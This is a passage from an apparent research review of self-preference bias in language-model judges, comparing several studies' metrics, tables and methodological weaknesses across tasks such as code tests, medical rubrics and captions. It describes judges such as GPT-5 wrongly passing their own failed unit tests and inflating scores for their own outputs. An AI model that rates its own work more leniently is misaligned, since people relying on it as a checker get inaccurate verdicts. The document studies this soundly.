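For example, a judge with an accuracy of 0.6, a deserved rate of 0.9 and a harmful rate of 0.45 might evaluate 100 pairs that each include its own answer. Its answer is better in 60 pairs, and it votes for itself in 54 of them. Its answer is worse in the other 40, and it votes for itself in 18. It therefore votes for itself 72 times, 12 more than the 60 that would be right, so the bias is 12 / 100, or 0.12. The formula gives the same result: 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12. For this judge, the legitimate ratio of Chen, Wei and colleagues would be 54 / 72, or 75%. This is easily confused with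 the deserved rate, which is 54 / 60, or 90%.

A judge can have zero total bias and still show a lot of harmful self-preference. If the deserved rate in the example fell to 0.7, both terms would be 0.18 and the bias would be zero, but the judge would still choose its own answer in 45% of the pairs it should lose. Conversely, a judge that votes at random has a bias of 0.40 if its own answers are better in only 10% of pairs. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues focus on the harmful rate.

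### Comparing with another model's wrong answer

The harmful rate of 0.45 still doesn't show that authorship matters, because the judge might favor any wrong answer at that rate, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues test this with a proxy response, another model's answer to the same question with the same reference outcome as the judge's own.

Suppose the judge answered 381 to the multiplication problem above, and an opponent answered 391. The judge first compares its own answer with the opponent's. Then it compares a third model's wrong answer, perhaps 401, with the same answer by the opponent. The second comparison is as hard to get right as the first, or nearly so, but the judge has no text of its own in it. The difference between the two probabilities estimates how much the judge favours its own text:

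excess = P(own wrong answer over opponent's) − P(proxy response over opponent's)

If several other models also failed the question, the researchers average over all of them. They then test whether the mean excess across questions is above zero.

If the judge in the worked example votes for proxy responses at an average rate of 0.40, only the remaining 0.05 of its 0.45 harmful rate comes from favoring itself. That means it would have cast 16 of its 18 undeserved self-votes for any equally wrong answer.

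The 0.45 matters to someone who needs correct verdicts, because an error does the same damage whatever caused it. For ranking several models by their results against a common opponent, the 0.05 matters more, because the judge favors the other models' wrong answers nearly as much as its own.

### Four earlier designs re-run

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 evaluation pairs. They re-ran the designs of Chen, Wei and colleagues; Chen, Wang and colleagues; and Panickssery and colleagues, along with a reading-comprehension test that Mahbub and Feng used in 2025. The table gives some of their results in percentage points. The column for proxy responses is the harmful rate minus the excess.

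| Test | Judge | Harmful rate | Rate for proxy responses | Excess | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 | 129 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 | 210 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3 | 14.8 | 0.5 | 56 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma 2 9B | 28.9 | 16.6 | 12.3 | 283 |
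| AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 32.3 | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Reading comprehension | Llama 4 Scout | 35.3 | 28.8 | 6.5 | 2,146 |
| CNN/DailyMail | GPT-4 | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |
| XSUM | GPT-4 | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 | 104 |

The excess was much smaller than the harmful rate in almost all of the 54 combinations of judge and test in the main table. It was zero or less in 21 of them, but positive and statistically significant at the 5% level in 28, where chance alone would produce about three. Llama 3.3 70B is one of the clearest cases. On the MMLU questions it had got wrong, it favored its own answers at a rate of 65.4%, and about 23 points of that remained after the control.

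The control also changes which models look most biased. On AlpacaEval, six sizes of Qwen2.5 judged their own answers against the same opponent, Llama 3.1 70B:

| Qwen2.5 model | Harmful rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8 | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest model had the highest harmful rate, but it also chose other models' inferior answers 50% of the time, so it was choosing almost at random. The two largest models made the fewest mistakes in their own favour, but they most clearly favoured their own inferior answers over those of other models. This reverses the finding of Chen, Wang and colleagues that bias shrinks with size, at least for this model family and this opponent.

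Roytburg and colleagues describe the study's best-known figure, 89.6%, in three ways. In the body of the paper, evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The abstract gives 89.6% as the share of self-preference covered by the results that stay significant, which would mean nearly the opposite. In the lay summary on the conference website, they write that genuine self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances, as if they had counted cases. The main table supports the version in the body, with an average relative drop from harmful rate to excess of 89.55% when the news summaries are excluded.

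That average weights every combination of judge and test equally, and it counts a drop as more than 100% when the excess is negative. Capping each drop at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. About half of the combinations kept a significant excess, so the average doesn't mean that nine judges in ten are free of self-preference.

Some other numbers in the paper's text differ from those in its main table. The text puts 5 of 11 models at or below zero on MATH500, but the table shows 7. For Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, the text reports a fall from 49% to 3.2%, while the table shows a fall from 39.1% to 6.8%. This section uses the table's figures.

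"Uncertainty" is also too narrow a name for what the control removes. Qwen2.5 32B got some MMLU questions wrong that the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B got right. On these questions, it gave its own answers 99.9% and proxy responses about 91%. It seems to have been confident in a false belief and favoured wrong answers from every source.

Roytburg and colleagues' second argument for uncertainty uses entropy, which measures how undecided a vote is. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are 50–50 and zero when one option has all the probability. Across the experiments, judges that were undecided about their own wrong answers also tended to be undecided about proxy responses, with a correlation of 0.85. This is weak evidence about favouritism, because entropy doesn't depend on which option a vote favours. If a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.7 in one vote and a proxy response 0.3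 in another, the two votes have the same entropy, even though its own answer gets 40 points more.

### The news summaries and the 2024 claim

The reversal was most striking on news summaries. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries 49.2% on CNN/DailyMail and 47.2% on XSUM, but gave other models' losing summaries about 67% and 70%. GPT-3.5 likewise gave its own losing summaries 22.2 and 19.8 points less than those of other models, respectively. On this evidence, both models lean towards other models' inferior summaries over their own.

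Two features of the re-run make this less decisive. GPT-5 supplied the reference verdicts, using a prompt that the researchers had first adjusted against a small set of human judgements. The proxy responses for GPT-4 came from newer models (Llama 3.1 405B, Hermes 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3). Because the reference verdicts record only which summary is better, not by how much, a proxy summary may lose narrowly where GPT-4's loses badly. GPT-4 may have preferred the proxy responses because they were better written.

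The new harmful rate is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 scores. If GPT-4's original average of 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail still held in the re-run, a harmful rate of 0.492 would be possible only if GPT-4's summary was better in at least 83% of pairs. The human readers in 2024 preferred GPT-4's summaries far less often than that, although they compared them only with other models' summaries. Either GPT-5 rates GPT-4's summaries much higher than people do, or the re-run didn't reproduce the original preference.

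This control weakens the first step in Panickssery and colleagues' argument, that models favour their own summaries more than quality justifies. The main evidence for that step is GPT-4's high scores, which can no longer be counted as favouritism without such a control. The re-run does not cover the fine-tuned models, and a general weakness at judging is unlikely to explain why GPT-3.5's self-preference rose sharply after training on recognition. The claim that training for recognition also strengthens preference is therefore about as well supported as before, with the same weaknesses.

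### How far the proxy control can be trusted

On subjective tasks, every result depends on reference verdicts that models produced. Roytburg and colleagues reused the three outside models of Chen, Wang and colleagues for AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and translation. Chance-corrected agreement among these models was moderate, between 0.60 and 0.68, but this may reflect shared preferences. If the models undervalue a style that a judge writes in and rightly rewards, the judge's deserved self-preference will look harmful. Roytburg and colleagues recommend human verdicts for future work.

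On checkable tasks the reference verdicts are sound, but strong models make few errors to study. Qwen2.5 72B's excess of 20 points on MATH500 comes from 20 cases. With so few cases, results for single opponents vary widely. Llama 3.3 70B's excess on the same test was 15.7 points against Mistral Small and −31.7 against Phi-3.5. This limitation matters because people most want to use the strongest models as judges, and those models also tend to show the largest excess.

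Proxy responses may also be wrong in a different way from the judge's answer. If a judge answers 381 when the correct answer is 391, a proxy response of 12 is also wrong by the reference verdict but much easier to reject. The judge's own answer would then get a higher probability just because it is more plausible, which would make the excess too large. The excess would be too small if the proxy response were more persuasive than the judge's own, as may have happened with the news summaries.

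Roytburg and colleagues report that judges and their proxies had similar overall win rates, with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests they were well matched on average, but it can't show that any particular pair of wrong answers was equally convincing. They also repeated the analysis on the three checkable tests, using only proxy responses that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. They describe the results as consistent with the main ones, with only two models changing sign, but their table shows three, although the values involved are small. That table's column for all proxy responses is also hard to reconcile with the main results. It lists Gemma 2 27B's excess as −6.8 points, whereas the main table's three figures for that model average 3.6.

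Even so, the same-answer comparison comes closest to isolating authorship, because the two texts reach the same wrong conclusion and differ only in how they get there. Most of the eleven judges showed no excess in this comparison, but Llama 3.3 70B showed an excess of 13.5 points, Qwen2.5 32B 11.8 and Qwen2.5 72B 7.9, each with a standard error of about 2.5 points. The shared answer can't explain these three judges' preference, so it must depend on something in the reasoning or wording of their own text.

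## How strongly recent models favour their own work

Llama 3.3 70B and the two Qwen2.5 models date from 2024. Several groups have tested newer judges, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and their results differ in both the direction and the size of the bias. Some judges favour their own work on one task and mark it down on another. Some of this variation seems real, and some comes from how each group calculates its score.

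### Twenty judges and answers of near-equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 prompts from AlpacaEval. Every model answered every prompt, and two outside models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same prompt as equally good if the answers' average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of these equally good answers in both orders and could reply only "A" or "B".

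Their score is the difference between two rates:

score = (rate of choosing its own answer in both orders) − (rate of choosing a designated third-party answer in both orders)

The second rate is a baseline from pairs in which the judge wrote neither answer and one answer is designated as the target.

The scores range from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. The 20 scores average about +0.02, so the models as a group showed almost no preference either way.

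The table shows nine of the models. The last two columns are derived from the published rates, in a way explained below.

| Judge | Own answer chosen in both orders | Baseline | Score | Same choice in both orders | Own share of those choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 68% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 83% | 68% |
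| Grok 4 Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 | 67% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 74% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.008 | 0.105 | −0.097 | 21% | 4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | −0.102 | 22% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% | 23% |

### What the baseline corrects for

The paper's baseline includes every third-party pair twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge chooses the same answer in both orders, exactly one of the two entries counts as a hit. If its choice changes with the order, neither does. The baseline is therefore always C / 2, where C is the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, regardless of which answers it prefers.

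Now let w be the share of its consistent choices that go to its own answer when one of the two is its own. If the judge is as consistent on these pairs as on third-party pairs, it chooses its own answer in both orders at a rate of C × w, and the score becomes:

score = C × (w − 0.5)

The score corrects for order effects. A judge that has no bias and picks the same answer in both orders on 60% of pairs will pick its own answer in both orders on 30% of pairs. Measured against 50%, that would look like a bias against its own answers, but the baseline is also 30%, so the score is correctly zero.

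The formula doesn't support Yang and colleagues' claim that the subtraction also removes a judge's general tastes in length and style. Suppose a judge always prefers a bulleted answer to a plain one, and picks by position when the formats match. It always writes in bullets, as do half of the other models. When it judges its own answers, half of the rivals are plain, so it chooses its own in both orders 50% of the time. Half of the third-party pairs contain one answer of each kind, so C is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.25. The judge scores +0.25, which would be the second-highest score in the study, even though it would treat any other model's bulleted answer the same way.

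The formula also limits how far an inconsistent judge's score can be from zero. Llama 3.2 3B has a baseline of 0.007, so it made the same choice in both orders in only about 1.4% of third-party pairs and followed position in nearly all the rest. Even if every consistent choice had gone to its own answers, its score would have been about +0.007, so its actual score of −0.001 is not evidence that it judges fairly.

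The last column of the table shows that when DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking were consistent, they almost never chose their own answers, a more one-sided pattern than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Their scores are less than half as negative as Claude's because they were so rarely consistent. The percentages in this column assume that each judge was equally consistent on both kinds of pair, which the published figures can't confirm.

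There is some doubt about the baseline because the paper lists between 554 and 948 baseline pairs per judge, while the definition implies several thousand. The researchers presumably used a sample. If they chose the target in each sampled pair at random, the baseline would still average C / 2. All 20 baselines are below 0.5, which is consistent with this.

### Whether the answers were equally good

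The two outside models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25 threshold for calling two answers equal. In some of the "equal" pairs, one answer must therefore be better than the other.

Errors in the marks could make strong models seem to favour themselves and weak models seem to favour others. Suppose a strong and a weak model both receive 8.5 for the same prompt. Because each mark contains some error and the strong model usually writes better answers, its answer is more likely to be the better one, and a fair judge would choose it more often. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo fit this pattern, with slightly negative scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes highly rated answers but still chooses those of other models, so this kind of error can't easily explain its score.

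Yang and colleagues checked their automatic matching against three experts, who sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. The method agreed with the experts on 79.8% of pairs. They had deliberately selected close cases, which makes the figure more impressive, but it is not corrected for chance agreement. They also repeated the calculation for LongCat and Claude with thresholds from 0 to 0.75. LongCat's result stayed between +0.266 and +0.336 and Claude's between −0.196 and −0.229, so at least the direction of these two results doesn't depend on the threshold.

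The paper contains two breakdowns by type of task, but their values differ for the same models and tasks, so neither is usable. A reliable breakdown might have shown whether the same judge's preference for its own work differs between stories and explanations.

### Failed tests and a ratio of 20

Pombal and colleagues avoided having to match quality by giving judges criteria that a program could check. They calculated their overestimation ratio for twelve judges, where a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the judge decides whether a program passes each unit test.

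| Judge | Accuracy | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failed tests wrongly passed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 15.8 | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13.0 | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 15.7 | 1.71 |
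| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | −1.8 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.83 |

Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and none had one significantly below it. GPT-5's ratio of 20.15 was by far the largest. It is a wrong-pass rate of 38.0% (128 of 337 failed tests) divided by an average of 1.9% for unrelated models.

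A small denominator can make a ratio very large. GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3 4B and Claude Haiku 4.5 all have a gap of about 16 percentage points between their own work and that of unrelated models, but their ratios are 5.97, 2.21 and 1.71. Llama 4 Maverick has a wider gap than these three but a ratio of only 1.34, because it wrongly passes more than half of all models' failed tests. GPT-5 has both the largest gap and the largest ratio, so it ranks first on either measure. Its ratio is as high as 20 mostly because it so rarely wrongly passes other models' code.

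GPT-5 can be highly accurate and still lenient towards its own failures because its programs pass about 94% of tests. The 128 wrong passes are only about 2% of its verdicts on its own code, and they would raise its measured pass rate by about two points. That error is modest for someone comparing coding scores, but a 38% miss rate is serious for someone who relies on GPT-5 to catch bugs in its own programs.

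GPT-5's bugs may also be harder to find than other models'. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs failed. The ratio was 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. The margins of error are wide because each comparison uses 209 to 247 tests. They also grouped the programs by how accurately the twelve judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups they highlight, and zero in the easiest one.

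These controls make it unlikely that difficulty explains the whole ratio. As with the wrong answers in mathematics, though, they don't separate the effect of authorship from that of a repeated mistake. GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when it writes a solution and when it judges one, and only testing it on a proxy response with the same bug could rule that out.

### Instructions and medical replies

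The results differ on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas" that a program can also check. Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but only Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen3 235B (1.30) were clearly above it. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.47, based on 7 wrong passes in 32 failed instructions, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, so the result is compatible with either a strong self-preference or none.

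HealthBench's medical criteria provide plenty of data. Six judges had ratios significantly above 1, led by GPT-5 at 1.54, and four had ratios significantly below 1, including Llama 4 Maverick at 0.71. The reference was a vote of five models, including GPT-oss-120B, whose own ratio was exactly 1.00. GPT-oss-120B had appeared neutral because its own vote helped set the reference, and its ratio rose to 1.26 when the researchers removed the GPT family's vote.

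A judge's measured self-preference also depends on which models it is compared with. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with models whose medical replies were of similar quality, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-5's score fell from 1.54 to 1.38 but remained the highest of the three.

The researchers also calculated how much each judge shifted each model's overall score, after subtracting the judge's average leniency. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. The reference scores of Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B are within 1.5 points of each other, so an increase of either size could change their order.

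Gemma 3 4B is a weak judge, and weak judges tend to pull low scores up and high scores down. This explains at most part of the bonus it gives itself, because it raised the two Llama 4 models' scores by less than 2 points, even though their reference scores were lower than its own. It raised Gemma 3 12B's score by 8.5 points, so much of the bonus seems to go to Gemma models in general.

Self-preference varied with the kind of criterion. Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to about 212,000 verdicts to estimate, for each topic, how much the odds of a wrong pass rise when a judge grades its own reply. The odds roughly doubled for criteria about emergency referrals and global health. They rose by a factor of 6.5 for communication, but the interval runs from about 1.1 to 38, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Negative criteria, which deduct points from replies that meet them, had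 a clearer but much smaller effect of about 8%. Across all topics and judges, authorship had no detectable effect, because judges that favoured their own replies offset those that disfavoured them.

### The format of the question

Pombal and colleagues also gave the judges the IFEval instructions in different formats. Some prompts contained one criterion, some all of them, some asked for the fraction of criteria met, and some asked which of two responses met the criteria better. To compare the formats, they converted every result into wins, ties and losses between models. A judge overestimated a model if it gave that model a win or a tie when the correct result was a loss.

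Self-preference was clearly strongest in pairwise comparison. It was lower, and about the same, in rubric evaluation and direct scoring, so splitting a verdict into separate criteria had no obvious advantage over asking for one score. Judging one criterion at a time led to slightly more self-preference than judging all of them together. The comparison covers only the nine models with public weights, because running GPT-5 and the Claude models in every format would have been too expensive.

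The researchers suggest that a judge can identify its own response more easily when a rival's stands next to it. A simpler possibility is that a pairwise judge has to reduce its whole impression of two responses to one choice, so a slight preference for a phrase or layout can decide a close case. That preference has less influence on a narrow question, such as whether a response contains a comma. When the judges used single criteria, at least 88% of the cases where they overrated their own work were ties that should have been losses. In those cases, they usually missed a fault in their own response and only occasionally ranked it above a better one.

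Most of the evidence in the earlier sections comes from pairwise comparisons, so it probably overstates how strongly models would favour their own work on a benchmark that uses rubrics.

### Captions, safety replies and revisions

Results were most uniform for image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that accept images each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 pictures. Every model then scored all the captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

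The researchers averaged the scores for each combination of judge and caption writer and then standardised them twice. The first standardisation puts all judges on the same scale, which removes differences in leniency. The second compares the 12 judges' scores for the same writer, which removes differences in caption quality. The final number for a judge's own captions shows how much higher it rated them than the other judges did, in standard deviations.

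All 12 judges scored above zero in both settings. This would happen by chance about once in 4,096 attempts, so the direction is convincing. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B.

The sizes are much harder to interpret. Suppose eleven judges rate a model's captions at exactly 0.70 and the model itself rates them at 0.71. The model's rating is then 3.3 standard deviations above the average of the twelve. If it had rated its captions at 0.90, the result would still be 3.3. A high standardised score therefore shows that one judge's rating is unlike the others, but not whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.20.

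The scores also depend on which other judges are included. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's low score was partly due to LLaVA-1.5, which gave Qwen's captions unusually low ratings and so widened the spread of ratings. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's score rose from 0.49 to 0.93. Removing the human references lowered Molmo-7B-D's score from 2.62 to 0.86 and raised GPT-4o's from 0.55 to 1.08.

A model can prefer its own work without considering who wrote it. In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges gave the caption a below-average score, but Gemini gave it full marks, probably because it had misread the picture in the same way when writing and when judging.

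*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, uses frontier models as judges and also tests those models. It checked whether any judge reported fewer failures for its own model family, and found no strong pattern of this kind. The comparison between models also stayed much the same across judges. A check like this can miss a small bias, but it suggests that self-preference didn't drive the benchmark's conclusions.

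A model could also show self-preference by resisting corrections to its own drafts. Researchers tested this on IFEval with models from four families. A program first confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit, either as the author in the same conversation or in a fresh conversation that presented the draft as neutral text. Across 85 comparisons, models rejected good edits 5.1 percentage points less often as authors than in fresh conversations (95% confidence interval for the difference: −12.9 to +2.7). The experiment was too small to detect differences below about 13 points. It also tests only the effect of being the author, because the draft's wording is equally familiar to the model in both conversations and any preference for familiar text would cancel out.

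### Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a hard case

It is tempting to summarise such results by saying that a certain model has a self-preference bias of a certain size. The measurements of Claude Sonnet 4.5 make that difficult:

| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General prompts, pairs of near-equal quality | Score of Yang and colleagues | −0.229 |
| LiveCodeBench | Ratio | 1.78 |
| IFEval, default setting | Ratio | 0.98 |
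| IFEval, reasoning effort set by the researchers | Ratio | 1.55 to 1.63 |
| HealthBench | Ratio | 0.93 |
| HealthBench | Shift in its own overall score | +1.5 points |

The model chose other models' answers on general prompts and passed too many of its own failed tests on code. On medical criteria, its ratio showed no clear leaning. Noise can't explain the contrast between the first two results, since both are far from neutral. On IFEval, changing the setting turned a neutral ratio into a significant one.

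The two HealthBench results differ in direction, although both come from the same verdicts. The ratio counts only unmet criteria that the judge marked as met. The overall score also depends on met criteria that the judge marked as unmet, and on the weight of each criterion. Claude may have wrongly marked criteria as unmet less often in its own replies than in those of other models, which would raise its score without affecting the ratio.

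Llama 4 Maverick shows an even clearer reversal, with a ratio significantly above 1 on code (1.34) and significantly below 1 on medical replies (0.71). Claims about self-preference therefore need to be specific to a model, task, format and measure. GPT-5 is more consistent, with ratios above 1 on all three of Pombal and colleagues' benchmarks, though its IFEval result could be due to chance.

### Whether stronger models are fairer

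Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models, but Roytburg and colleagues reversed that finding for one model family once they added proxy responses. The newer studies give little support to the idea that more capable models are fairer judges.

Yang and colleagues tested each judge on 100 pairs in which one answer was better by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen judges chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of these favoured their own work by more than 0.08, four favoured others' by more than 0.08, and three were in between. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 both chose the better answer 82% of the time, but the older one favoured its own work by 0.024 and the newer one by 0.226.

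The researchers call the six judges "Machiavellian", meaning that they recognise quality and still favour themselves. The experiment gives no evidence that the judges act strategically, and a preference for a certain style would produce the same result. The researchers also write that stronger models often show larger bias, but this pattern is partly a product of their formula. Five of the seven judges that fell short of 80% were so inconsistent that their bias scores could hardly have gone beyond about 0.11 in either direction.

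In the test of judging ability, GLM-4.5-Air chose the better answer in only 52% of the easy pairs, and the paper labels it an incompetent randomiser. Yet its baseline implies that it chose the same answer in both orders in 83% of the close pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Either it has firm preferences unrelated to quality, or something went wrong in one of the two tests.

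On LiveCodeBench, the four most accurate judges have four of the five highest ratios. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show how this can happen. Both wrongly passed 38.0% of their own failed tests, but GPT-5 wrongly passed only 1.9% of other models' failures, compared with Haiku's 22.3%, which made it more accurate overall but less even-handed.

More reasoning didn't remove the difference either. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71 at every level of reasoning effort, with wide margins of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92% when the researchers set its reasoning effort, and its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. If the extra reasoning helped it mainly with other models' mistakes, the ratio would rise without its verdicts on its own work getting worse.

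## Why a model might favour its own text

GPT-5 misses far more failed tests in its own programs than in other models' programs, but its error rates don't show why. Researchers have proposed four explanations, each with a testable prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the judge identifies the text as its own | Preference rises and falls with recognition | The judge prefers its own text without being able to identify it |
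| Familiarity: the judge likes text it finds predictable | Equally predictable text by others does just as well | The judge's own text still wins against equally predictable text |
| Shared taste or mistakes: whatever shaped the answer also shapes the verdict | Preference survives a change of wording, and extends to others' text with the same content | The judge favours its own text over another text with the same argument and the same mistake |
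| Stated author: the judge reacts to an authorship label | The label changes the mark for an identical text | An identical text gets the same mark under every label |

Several of these causes may affect the same judge. An observation in the last column shows that a cause can't fully explain the judge's preference, but that cause may still contribute to it.

### Familiar text and perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and perplexity combines the probabilities it gave to the words that actually followed:

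perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the words of a three-word text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If each word had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so it usually gives its own text low perplexity, although it usually does the same for stock phrases from any author.

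Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that self-preference is a side effect of judges favouring low-perplexity text. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers by two models, and had eight of the models judge the same pairs. Their bias score is how often a judge agreed with people who preferred its answer, minus how often it agreed with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.52. It agreed in 94.5% of the pairs where people preferred its answer (1,852 of 1,960), but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other one (118 of 278).

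Some of that difference may come from errors in the human votes, because GPT-4 won 88% of these pairs. If 5% of all votes were wrong, about 103 of GPT-4's 278 losses should have been wins. A flawless judge would favour GPT-4 in those cases and get a bias score of about 0.36.

To test familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six open models they could examine (two versions of Vicuna, Koala and oasst-pythia) favoured the less perplexing answer more strongly than people did. For these four, the pattern was similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, as the familiarity explanation predicts. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low perplexity more than people did, but the data contained no human votes on those models' own answers.

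The evidence has a large gap because the test of what causes self-preference leaves out GPT-4, the judge that shows it most strongly. GPT-4's developer does not release the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Among the models tested, oasst-pythia shows that favouring familiar text does not always lead to self-preference. It favoured familiar text, and its own text was more familiar to it than others', yet it slightly underrated its own answers relative to human judgements.

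Later measurements suggest that familiarity has a limited effect. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

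Pombal and colleagues recalculated their ratio for the nine judges with public weights, comparing the judges' own outputs with others' outputs of similar perplexity. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench but only 1.03 on HealthBench. Familiarity could therefore account for nearly all of the self-preference on these medical replies, but not on code. The other quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios.

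### Whether models can recognise their own text

Recognition can cause self-preference only if models can recognise their own text, and studies disagree on whether they can. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested this with a method based on banks' security questions. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should help them identify themselves, and all ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each model then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

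Davidson and colleagues asked models which of two answers they had written. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's in 88% of pairs, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's in only about 30%. Weaker models tended to pick stronger models' answers as their own. The pattern was much the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred. They seemed to choose the answer they judged best and then identify it as theirs, whereas the recognition explanation requires a model to recognise its own text first and prefer it for that reason.

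The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Know Thyself?*, ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, read one text at a time and picked its author from a list of the ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these two families.

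St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to the format of the tests. They evaluated up to 21 models and found that models recognised their own text better when they compared two texts than when they saw only one, and that recognition varied between kinds of text, such as code and summaries. A pair gives the model more evidence, but it also lets the model pick the better text. In pairs, how often models claimed their own text was closely related to how often they rated it higher (R² between 0.61 and 0.89 across kinds of text).

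To separate recognition from quality, the study used Elo ratings, which summarise how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. Models recognised their own text more easily when the rival had a lower rating. At equal ratings, 21 of 23 judge configurations still recognised their own text more than 50% of the time in the main pairwise format, and for 17 of them the whole confidence interval was above 50%.

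This is the best evidence that many models have some ability beyond picking the better text, but it relies on people's ratings of quality. A model's preferences may have shaped its answer, so it could prefer that answer to another that people rate equally highly. If it then identifies whichever answer it prefers as its own, it will score above 50% without recognising its own text.

### A direction inside Llama 3

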